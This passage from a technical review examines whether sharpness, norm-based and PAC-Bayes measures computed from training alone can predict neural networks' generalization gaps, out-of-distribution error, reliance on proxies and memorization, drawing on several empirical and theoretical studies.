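A measure can predict well on average and still be wrong every time in some comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization is only as strong as its weakest prediction. It scores 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with varying learning rate, width, depth and training set size.

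Dziugaite and colleagues compared pairs of training configurations that differ in one respect, such as a depth of three layers versus four. They call each pair of configurations an environment. They trained ten networks with different random seeds under each configuration, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of these network pairs that a measure orders wrongly, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. It is 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for a coin flip. An average sign-error equals (1 − Ψ)/2, so it contains the same information as Ψ. They instead took the highest sign-error in any environment.

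By this standard, all 24 measures failed completely. For each one, there was at least one environment in which it ordered every pair wrongly. The standard is severe, because one bad environment is enough, so the researchers also looked at each type of change separately:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that the gap would shrink as the training set grew. Some bounds that multiply the layers' weight norms went the wrong way, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.
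- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to the weights did better than most, but its success depended on the exact change. It worked when depth went from three to four and failed completely when depth went from four to five. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 1. Width barely affected the gap in these networks, and only 328 of 4,000 environments showed a difference larger than the noise.
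- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The most reliable of these predictions is also the least useful, since developers already expect more training data to help.

On average, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well in both studies, and spectral norms did badly. The studies disagree about depth. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted its effect on CIFAR-10 well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. The networks Dziugaite and colleagues used covered a different range of settings and had no dropout, so a measure's score on one collection of networks may not carry over to another, even with the same dataset.

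### Sharpness and complexity together

PAC-Bayes theory suggests that sharpness and complexity matter jointly, but Jiang and colleagues found that adding the weight norm to sharpness made little difference. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked whether this was because of the formula that combined the two. They paired four sharpness measures with four complexity measures and tested each of the sixteen pairs without using a formula to combine them.

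Their test assumes only that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should have a smaller generalization gap. If one network is flatter but more complex, the test makes no prediction. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of predictions that turn out wrong:

Pareto contradiction rate = (pairs with the wrong order of gaps) / (pairs for which there is a prediction)

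For example, suppose that four networks have the following values, and consider two possible sets of gaps.

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap, case 1 | Gap, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Network A is the flattest but also the most complex, so pairs that include it give no prediction. The other three pairs predict that B should have a smaller gap than C and D, and that C should have a smaller gap than D. All three predictions are right in case 1, so the contradiction rate is 0%. In case 2, B has a larger gap than both C and D, so two of the three predictions are wrong and the rate is 66.7%. Measures unrelated to the gap would give a rate of about 50%.

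Cheng and colleagues applied this test to 12 combinations of architecture, optimizer and dataset. For each combination, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the networks whose training loss fell to 0.01 or below, leaving 24 to 58 networks. The table gives contradiction rates for three of the sixteen pairs. "Local" sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian, which describes only very small weight changes. "Large-scale" sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. ResNet18, VGG13 and WideResNet are convolutional networks, and SGD and AdamW are optimizers.

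| Networks | Local sharpness, weight norm | Large-scale sharpness, weight norm | Large-scale sharpness, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, SGD | 13.4% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
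| ResNet18 and VGG13, with and without batch normalization, pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

The scale of the noise mattered far more than whether sharpness was measured as an average or a worst case. Local sharpness, which uses small noise, often ranked networks no better than chance, but sharpness measured with large noise ranked the same networks almost correctly. The function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on fixed reference inputs, was the most reliable complexity measure. Pairs of measures that included it still worked when the researchers pooled different architectures, optimizers and datasets, while pairs that included the weight norm often failed.

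No pair of measures worked well for WideResNets without batch normalization. The best of the sixteen misordered 27.7% of network pairs, and the function norm alone misordered 29.1%, so adding sharpness hardly helped. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such cases need better measurements or a third factor.

These are the best in-distribution results so far for measures of this kind, but the contradiction rate may make them look better than they are. It leaves out every pair for which sharpness and complexity disagree, and these may be the hardest to order. For ResNet18 with SGD, large-scale sharpness alone misordered 13.3% of pairs, and the function norm alone misordered 25.7%. The drop to 1.5% could come partly from combining them and partly from skipping the difficult pairs.

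The function norm may also predict the gap better because of how the gap is defined. Cheng and colleagues define it as test loss minus training loss, while Jiang and colleagues used classification error. Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a network with larger outputs is usually more confident. The function norm could therefore predict the gap in loss partly because it reflects confidence, even among networks that make the same number of mistakes.

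### Error on data from a different source

All of these studies measured error on new in-distribution data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab ran a similar search for signals that predict error on out-of-distribution data. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three benchmarks that divide their images by source. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits at different rotations, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained each network on some of the sources and tested it on another. For every choice of training sources, they drew 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout.

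They scored each measure by Spearman's rank correlation with out-of-distribution error. Like τ, it runs from −1 to 1, but it compares each network's positions in the two rankings and usually gives somewhat larger numbers. The last column below shows the correlation after combining a measure with in-distribution error, using separate weights for each set of training sources.

| Measure | Needs unlabelled inputs from the new source? | Alone | With in-distribution error |
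|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution error, from held-out labels | No | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy of predictions on new inputs | Yes | 0.734 | 0.812 |
| Entropy of predictions on training inputs | No | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Fisher alignment | Yes | 0.441 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | Depends on the version | 0.420 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | No | 0.39 | 0.712 |
| Feature distance (MMD) | Yes | 0.283 | 0.829 |
| Sharpness | No | 0.117 | 0.713 |

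Entropy measures the network's uncertainty and is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Fisher alignment measures whether the outputs are sensitive to the same weight changes on training inputs as on new ones. The Jacobian norm measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input, and can be computed on training inputs or new ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the network's internal features are for training inputs and new inputs.

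Entropy on new inputs is the best single measure, but it is not a training-only signal because it requires collecting those inputs. Of the measures in the table, only entropy on training inputs, the path norm and sharpness clearly qualify. The first two correlate moderately with out-of-distribution error, but combining any of the three with in-distribution error does not predict out-of-distribution error noticeably better than in-distribution error alone. Vedantam and colleagues suggest that the path norm and training entropy work mainly because they predict in-distribution error. On RotatedMNIST, for example, training entropy had a correlation of 0.857 with in-distribution error.

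Developers nearly always have a held-out test set, which would therefore make these three signals redundant in this setting. But the test set would not be enough to predict error on new sources, because networks with the same in-distribution accuracy differed considerably on them.

Training-only signals are also limited because they give each network a single value, while its error depends on which new inputs it is tested on. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees did better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. They were also more confident at 15 degrees, so the entropy of their predictions reflected the difference. A signal computed from only the weights and training data could not reflect it, because it has no information about the new inputs.

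Vedantam and colleagues flipped signs where necessary to make each measure's correlation with error positive, so the table doesn't show whether flatter networks did better. They list the measures whose correlation had the same sign on all three benchmarks, which include the path norm and training entropy but not sharpness.

### Flatter networks with larger errors

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues directly examined the sign of the correlation between sharpness and error, using larger models. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with error across models, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, which should make error easier to predict than in the earlier studies. They also used adaptive sharpness so that rescaling the weights could not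 distort the results.

Their first collection was 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The models differed in data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rate, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The table shows how average-case sharpness correlated with error on ImageNet and on four test sets with different kinds of images. A positive τ means flatter models had lower error. The two columns differ only in whether the calculation first rescales each input's class scores to a standard size.

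| Test images | τ with normalized scores | τ without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.46 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 0.31 | −0.57 |
| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles and in unusual places) | 0.39 | −0.60 |

Normalization doesn't change which class a model chooses, and both versions of sharpness are reasonable. Yet on every test set, flat models appear better under one version and worse under the other. Without normalization, using four times as much noise also changed the correlation on ImageNet from −0.55 to 0.13. Worst-case sharpness, which earlier work had favoured, had correlations near zero with normalization and mostly between −0.2 and −0.45 without it.

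The second collection contained the original CLIP, an image model trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with random training settings. In distribution, sharpness was only weakly related to error. For worst-case sharpness without normalization, τ was 0.20 on ImageNet, but −0.51 on ImageNet-R, −0.58 on ImageNet-A and −0.51 on ObjectNet, so models that were flatter by this measure tended to do worse on unfamiliar images. Most other versions of sharpness also gave negative correlations on these three test sets, but average-case sharpness with normalized scores and the largest amount of noise had correlations of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

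The third collection bears most directly on proxies. It consisted of 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and had nearly the same error on new in-distribution examples from the MNLI dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked at the copies' error on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. On one part of HANS, the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

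A useful training-only signal would have separated the copies at the two ends of this range. Worst-case sharpness correlated only weakly with error on the three parts of HANS, at between −0.24 and −0.07. For average-case sharpness, the sign of the correlation depended on which shortcut the test exposed. It reached a fairly strong −0.58 on the part that tests word overlap, where flatter models again did worse, but the correlations on another part were positive, at up to 0.24.

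Andriushchenko and colleagues also checked whether these results were due to using transformers instead of convolutional networks, to the much larger datasets, or to incomplete training. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same kind of data augmentation, flatter networks clearly did better. Across all the ResNets, however, τ ranged from −0.53 to 0.30, depending on the definition of sharpness and the amount of noise. For vision transformers, τ was negative under every definition, ranging from −0.68 to −0.04. They concluded that their evidence did not support these explanations.

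In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found a similar reversal in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Local sharpness alone misordered 84.8% of pairs, so the flatter of two networks usually had the larger in-distribution gap. With large-scale noise, the figure fell to 26.6%. Choosing the right scale can therefore restore the expected sign in distribution, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it also does so out of distribution.

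### A bound that favours flat minima

Some theoretical work points the other way. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derived a guarantee in which flatter networks tolerate changes in the data better. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. A network is robust if its loss on any example differs by at most ε from its loss on a training example in the same cell. With n training examples, n examples from the new source, and losses no larger than M, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

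loss on new source ≤ training loss + M · d + 2ε + 3M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n )

Here d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the share of training examples in a cell and the share of new examples in it. If the new data differs from the training data only within cells, d is zero.

The bound on out-of-distribution loss depends on sharpness through ε. For one type of network, Zou and colleagues prove that ε is likely to stay below a limit that grows with the squared weight norm times the trace of the Hessian, so a flatter network has a smaller upper bound on this loss. They report that the theory agrees with experiments on ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and deep classifiers, including a test on RotatedMNIST.

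This is consistent with the results for transformers, because the evidence comes from different settings. The proof linking ε to sharpness covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared complete transformers trained in many different ways. Also, of two networks, the one with the higher bound on its error may still do better on new data.

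The bound is most informative for small shifts. If none of the new examples fall in the same cells as the training examples, d equals 2 and the bound exceeds M, the largest possible loss, so it holds for any network, flat or sharp. Computing d also requires examples from the new source, so the complete bound is not a training-only signal, although the sharpness term is. A developer who used only the sharpness term would have to assume that deployment data stays close to the training data.

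Vedantam and colleagues also used RotatedMNIST as one of their three benchmarks. The average correlation between sharpness and error across the three was only 0.117. A favourable result on rotated digits may therefore depend on the type of shift and on which networks the researchers compare.

The evidence supports limited use of these signals for predicting in-distribution error. In many image-classification settings, large-scale sharpness and the function norm can together rank networks by their generalization gap, though a developer with a held-out test set can measure that gap directly. On out-of-distribution data, low sharpness went with lower error in some comparisons and higher error in others, sometimes for the same models. A developer would need test results from the new distribution to know whether low sharpness indicated lower or higher error.

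## Why do correlational studies mislead?

A signal can correlate with error across thousands of networks and still fail to predict the error of a new one. The correlation may come from training settings that change both quantities, or it may hold only for the kinds of network that standard training produces. Some signals also change a lot when a network's behaviour barely changes. Most studies compare signals with in-distribution error, which can be the same for a network that learned the intended rule and one that learned a proxy.

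### Settings that change both sharpness and error

Suppose that a researcher trains four networks, two at each of two learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Network | Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 6% |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 10% |
| D | 0.01 | 6 | 9% |

Across all four networks, sharpness and error have a linear correlation of 0.88. Ranking by sharpness orders four of the six pairs correctly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. But at each learning rate the flatter network has the higher error, so τ is −1 within both groups. The pooled correlation arises only because the higher learning rate lowers both sharpness and error. A developer who used sharpness to choose between A and B would choose the worse network.

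Averaging over settings can hide the problem too. Suppose A and C had weak weight decay, and B and D had strong. The granulated score that Jiang and colleagues introduced would be the mean of +1 for learning rate and −1 for weight decay, which is 0, the same score as for a measure unrelated to error.

The learning rate affects sharpness because gradient descent can't settle in a sharp minimum if its steps are too large. In a direction with curvature h, the loss near a minimum is about ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. Gradient descent can therefore settle at curvatures up to 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, but only up to 20 with a rate of 0.1.

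*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) isolates this effect by training networks from the same initial weights and changing only the learning rate η. Most of the networks were small and trained on 5,000 images. Below a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and the sum of the absolute weights hardly changed. Above it, sharpness fell roughly in line with 2/η while the sum of the absolute weights rose. Test error fell above the critical rate, but in some settings it rose again as the rate increased further. In those settings, a study that sampled only the lower rates would find that flatter networks do better, while one that sampled only the highest rates would find that they do worse. Networks with a smaller sum of absolute weights would do worse in the first study and better in the second.

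Much of the interest in sharpness comes from experiments with batch size, the number of examples used for each training step. Networks trained with large batches tended to reach sharper minima and generalize worse. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) helped establish this pattern, but it also reported that remedies for large-batch training reduced the generalization gap while still leading to relatively sharp minima.

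Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found that flatter minima don't always come with better test accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy and measured the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is lower at flatter minima. With batches of 100 images, a higher learning rate gave flatter minima and better test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still gave flatter minima, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Raising the learning rate and batch size in proportion, while keeping batches small, lowered the eigenvalue but left accuracy about the same. Very high dropout lowered the eigenvalue and made accuracy worse. Batch normalization improved accuracy at high learning rates without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

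The learning rate also helps explain why flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unfamiliar images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates went with lower sharpness both in networks trained from scratch and in fine-tuned CLIP models. A high learning rate often improves generalization when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning it distorts features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, and the original features work better on unfamiliar images. A higher learning rate thus lowers sharpness in both cases but has opposite effects on error.

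Real data can also show the reverse of the four-network example. Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets, sharpness predicted error well only when the networks being compared had the same data augmentation. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay affect the amount of random noise in training, as the learning rate does. Varying all four may therefore look like four separate tests but largely repeat the same one.

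### Signals that change when behaviour does not

Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if small changes to training drastically alter its value or trend but barely affect the network's performance. In one test, they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a version of the task where random guessing gives about 50% error. They also trained it on images whose pixels they had randomly scrambled, destroying nearly all the usable information.

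| Optimizer and images | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, intact | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 | 0.101 |
| Adam, intact | 1.6% | 0.173 | 4.5 | 0.101 |
| SGD, scrambled | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 | 0.504 |
| Adam, scrambled | 43.7% | 0.081 | 4.2 | 0.504 |

Switching the optimizer from SGD to Adam divided the path norm by about 17,000 but changed the error by less than one percentage point. With either optimizer, scrambling the images raised the error almost to chance but lowered both the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure, so both measures incorrectly indicated better generalization for the network that had learned almost nothing useful. In a fully connected network, however, scrambling raised both measures along with the error.

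The learning rate can also reverse the relationship between a measure and memorization. Zhang and Louis corrupted a growing share of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, so that the network had more noise to memorize. With SGD, the path norm fell as corruption increased at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at 0.1. A developer who learned from the runs at 0.1 that a high path norm indicates memorization would draw the wrong conclusion from the runs at 0.001.

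The PAC-Bayes measure in the table is less sensitive to such changes, but it has another weakness. For n training examples, it is

√( (‖w‖² / (4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

where σ is the size of the noise added to the weights and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50s trained with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly, with CIFAR-10 the hardest, but the measure had nearly the same value on all three at each training set size. The data affects this formula only through n, the weight norm and the tolerated noise, and these evidently didn't reflect how hard the task was.

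To compare measures on one scale, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. They calculated the typical factor by which each measure differed within a pair. The networks varied in learning rate, optimizer, stopping rule and random seed.

| Measure | Typical factor at nearly equal error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
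| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

Squaring a measure squares its factor but doesn't change how it ranks networks. The factor for the spectral norm product is enormous largely because the measure multiplies across many layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it amounts to a factor of about 3 per layer. A measure could also vary a lot among networks with equal error and still rank networks with different errors well, if it varied even more among those. The number of weights is perfectly stable here because it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Zhang and Louis therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure.

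They also examined the 2022 compression bounds, which add the compressed network's training error to a penalty for its complexity. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this error was large and approached the compressed network's test error as the training set grew. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the penalty, hardly changed with the number of examples. The bound was therefore tight mainly because it included an error rate close to the test error. That error rate depends on how much the compression damaged the network, so it explains little about why the original network generalizes.

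Zhang and Louis show that training can produce something similar to the extreme rescaled copies that Dinh and colleagues constructed, which a defender of norm-based measures might dismiss as rare in practice. In a network with suitable normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by c leaves the function unchanged but divides the gradient by c. An equivalent step must be c times as long, so it needs a learning rate c² times as high. From this, they prove that a run with a fixed learning rate has an exact counterpart whose learning rate grows exponentially. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but the gap in size between their weights keeps growing. In a small network trained on MNIST, faster learning rate growth raised the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. Such learning rate schedules are unusual,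 but the test is clean because any difference between the exact counterparts is unrelated to behaviour.

The function-space bound in the first table, the one based on randomly drawn weights, did better. It depends on P, the probability that such weights fit every training label. For two classes and error ε, the bound is

−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are small allowed probabilities of failure. If 10,000 labels were unrelated to the images, P would be about 2^(−10,000), or 10^(−3,010), and the bound on the error would be about 0.50. The value for scrambled images, 0.504, is almost exactly that. The value of 0.101 for intact images corresponds to a P of roughly 10^(−455), which is tiny but vastly larger. The bound also ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order and followed the decline in error as training sets grew.

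Part of this stability comes from ignoring the trained network. Zhang and Louis approximate P by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out how finite networks learn new features from data. The bound also applies to a random function among those that fit the training set, which may differ from the network a developer deploys. Developers can use the bound to compare datasets or architectures, but not to detect that a particular training run went wrong.

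### Solutions missing from the sample

Researchers can correlate signals with error only in networks that their training methods produce. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that predicts a label from the sign of w · x. The training rule picks the shortest vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A short w therefore means the boundary lies far from the nearest example, and a valid error bound uses this length. But doubling w after training doubles the length without changing any prediction, so the length is informative only because the training rule picked the shortest w that met the margin requirement.

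*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) reports a similar dependence for sharpness in neural networks. The inputs in its task are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. This is a version of the XOR problem, since the label depends only on whether those two numbers are equal. The network has one layer of ReLU units with biases and fits the training set exactly.

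For squared error, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is twice the average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the training examples, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose an example activates just one hidden unit, with activation a and outgoing weight v. The output va must equal the label, which is 1 or −1. The outgoing weight contributes a² to ‖∇f(x)‖², and the incoming weights and bias contribute v²(d + 1). Their sum is at least 2√(d + 1), with equality when a² = √(d + 1). Wen and colleagues prove that activating more units can't lower this minimum. The flattest possible solutions therefore have a trace of 4√(d + 1), which is about 22.3 for d = 30.

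Two very different networks reach this minimum:

- **A memorizer** has one hidden unit for each training example, and that unit responds to no other input. On new inputs, every unit is off and the output is 0, which counts as wrong. With 100 training examples and d = 30, it is right on about one in ten million possible inputs.
- **A rule learner** has four active units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. For example, relu(a(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) equals a when both numbers are 1, and zero otherwise. This network is right on every input.

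Each training example activates one unit with the same strength in both networks, so this measure of sharpness can't distinguish them. In this case the weight norm can, because a unit that responds to only one of the 2³⁰ inputs needs sizeable weights on all 30 numbers and a large bias. The memorizer's weight norm is therefore about 40 times the rule learner's.

The solution that training finds depends on the architecture. Wen and colleagues trained several variants with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for flat minima, using 100 examples and d = 30.

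| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did the network trained with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, given enough examples | Yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes, almost perfectly |

In networks with biases, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solutions did much worse on new data. In networks with layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations for each input, some flat solutions also memorize the training data, but SAM didn't find them, and it isn't known why. A researcher who studied only networks with layer normalization might conclude that flatness ensures generalization, because the sample would contain no flat solutions that memorize. The proofs cover small networks on an artificial task, so they don't show how common such solutions are in larger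 networks.

The best measure can also depend on the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear model whose coefficients are the products of two sets of weights. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients (1.5, 0) are therefore flatter than (1, 1) by the average-case measure but sharper by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure suits tasks in which only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits tasks in which many do, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the correct rule.

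### Regularizers and diagnostics

Developers often add a regularizer to training, such as a penalty on large weights, because it improves accuracy. That improvement does not show that the penalized quantity indicates how well a finished network generalizes. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a regularizer, which works if penalizing the quantity improves a network in a particular setting, from a diagnostic, whose lower values must go with better generalization across many trained networks.

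Weight decay shows how the first can hold without the second. In the normalized networks that Zhang and Louis analysed, the overall size of the weights has no effect on the output, but weight decay still affects learning because it keeps the weights small, so each step changes their direction more. In a special case of their theorem, training without momentum at learning rate η and weight decay λ gives the same function at every step as training with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² per step. With a starting rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the weights in the second run would be about 150 times as large after 100,000 steps. Both runs would get the full benefit of weight decay, but a developer who judged complexity by weight norm would conclude that the second network was far more complex.

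The success of SAM is also weak evidence that flatness is a good diagnostic. Kaur and colleagues found that with small batches, a stronger SAM penalty lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy no longer improved and sometimes fell. An idealized SAM would add (ρ²/2) times the top eigenvalue to the loss at a minimum, where ρ sets the size of the weight change, but the practical algorithm penalizes something closer to ρ times the length of the gradient. SAM's benefits could come from effects on training that the final sharpness doesn't reflect.

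Cheng and colleagues expect a good diagnostic to be a promising regularizer as well, but using one signal for both purposes is risky. Penalizing a signal steers training toward solutions with low values of it, and the sample on which researchers tested the signal may not have included those solutions. In the XOR network with biases, penalizing sharpness produced flatter but worse networks.

### A perfect predictor of the gap would miss proxies

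Even a signal that avoided these problems and ranked every network correctly by generalization gap would miss a proxy like the one in CoinRun. If the proxy agrees with the intended rule on all in-distribution data, a network that learned the proxy has the same gap as one that learned the rule, so a signal that depended only on the gap would have the same value for both.

A study that aims to explain ordinary generalization can reasonably measure the in-distribution gap. But a signal's high correlation with that gap is not evidence that the signal can detect proxies, no matter how many networks the study includes.

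The argument hardly changes if the proxy occasionally disagrees with the intended rule in distribution. If they disagree on one in 1,000 in-distribution inputs, the two networks' error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 test images and an error rate near 5%, the standard error of each measured rate is about 0.2 points. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks whose gaps differed by less than the noise. This makes sense for predicting the gap, but it would remove a pair like this one.

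Tests of fragility have a related limitation. Zhang and Louis fault a measure for varying among networks with nearly equal test error, but any signal that separated a proxy learner from an intended-rule learner would have to vary in this way. Some of the variation they recorded could in principle reflect differences in the learned rule. This is impossible in their runs with growing learning rates, where the functions are identical, but possible in their comparisons between optimizers.

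### Better measures, interventions and pairs of factors

Defenders of training-only signals can answer several of these criticisms, for example by using measures less sensitive to the scale of the weights, such as adaptive sharpness or the function norm. This removes the most obvious weakness, although the function norm still depends on the network's confidence. Zhang and Louis reply that they also tested normalized and margin-based measures and still found reversals. They accept that optimizers can change what a network learns, and that a good measure should change when this happens.

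Interventions address the problem of common causes. Dziugaite and colleagues change one setting at a time, so differences in depth, for example, can't create a correlation that seems to be about the learning rate. But the setting they change can still affect the signal and the error separately. In the four-network example, comparing A with C and B with D would show sharpness perfectly predicting the effect of the learning rate, even though it predicts wrongly between networks with the same learning rate. A stronger test changes the signal in several ways and checks whether the error changes with it, as Kaur and colleagues did for the top eigenvalue.

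A signal can give a useful warning without causing errors, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues note that insisting on causal measures could exclude some that work well in a range of situations. This defence of correlational measures holds as long as new networks resemble those in the original study, so it is weaker for developers who keep changing their architectures and training methods.

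The third response is that earlier studies lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into one number. Large-scale sharpness and the function norm succeeded together in pooled collections, which is good evidence that the pair doesn't depend on one training recipe. Predicting the size of the gap was harder. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks across architectures and optimizers, a linear formula using the pair explained only 32% of the gap's variation. A developer setting a fixed warning threshold would need to predict the gap's size as well as the order of the networks.

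Using two factors together can also help with some of the missing solutions, as the weight norm does for the XOR memorizer. But Cheng and colleagues again sampled only networks from standard training, so their results can't rule out other solutions on which both factors fail.

None of these responses changes the outcome the studies measure. To test whether a signal detects proxies, researchers need networks that have similar in-distribution error but behave differently on distinguishing inputs. The BERT copies that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined come close to this, and sharpness did not reliably identify the ones that used shortcuts. The copies differed only in random seed, so differences in training settings can't explain that failure.

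## Can the signals tell a learned rule from memorization?

A network that memorizes has to store something for every training example, while a learned rule covers any number of them. If the extra storage leaves a trace in the weights, a training-only signal could detect memorization. Researchers have looked for such traces mainly in two settings where they know what kind of learning took place: training on random labels, where there is no rule to learn, and grokking, where the same network first memorizes and later learns the rule.

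### True labels and random labels

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* trained a convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with random ones. All the networks reached zero training error. The networks trained on random labels were more complex by all four margin-normalized norms the researchers tried, including the path norm and the spectral norm product, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. This makes sense because the network needs new capacity to fit each extra random label, whereas an extra correct label mostly agrees with what it has already learned.

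Sharpness alone did worse because it ranked only the larger networks correctly. Among smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp. Combining sharpness with the norm fixed this. At an average-case sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had higher norms.

In a second experiment, the researchers produced partial memorization by training networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 correct labels perfectly, but test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone again predicted test error poorly.

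These comparisons kept the architecture fixed. When the researchers varied the number of hidden units in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, larger networks had lower test error, but some of the norms rose beyond 128 units. Zhang and Louis found that, with corrupted labels, the learning rate can reverse the relationship. A high norm is therefore evidence of memorization only in comparison with networks trained in the same way. Developers could create a reference point without held-out data by shuffling their training labels and training again. That would show the norms that complete memorization produces in their setting, but not how much memorization an intermediate value indicates.

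### How grokking works

In grokking, test accuracy rises suddenly long after training accuracy is perfect. The architecture, data and training settings stay the same while the network goes from memorizing the training examples to learning the rule, so none of these can explain a change in a signal.

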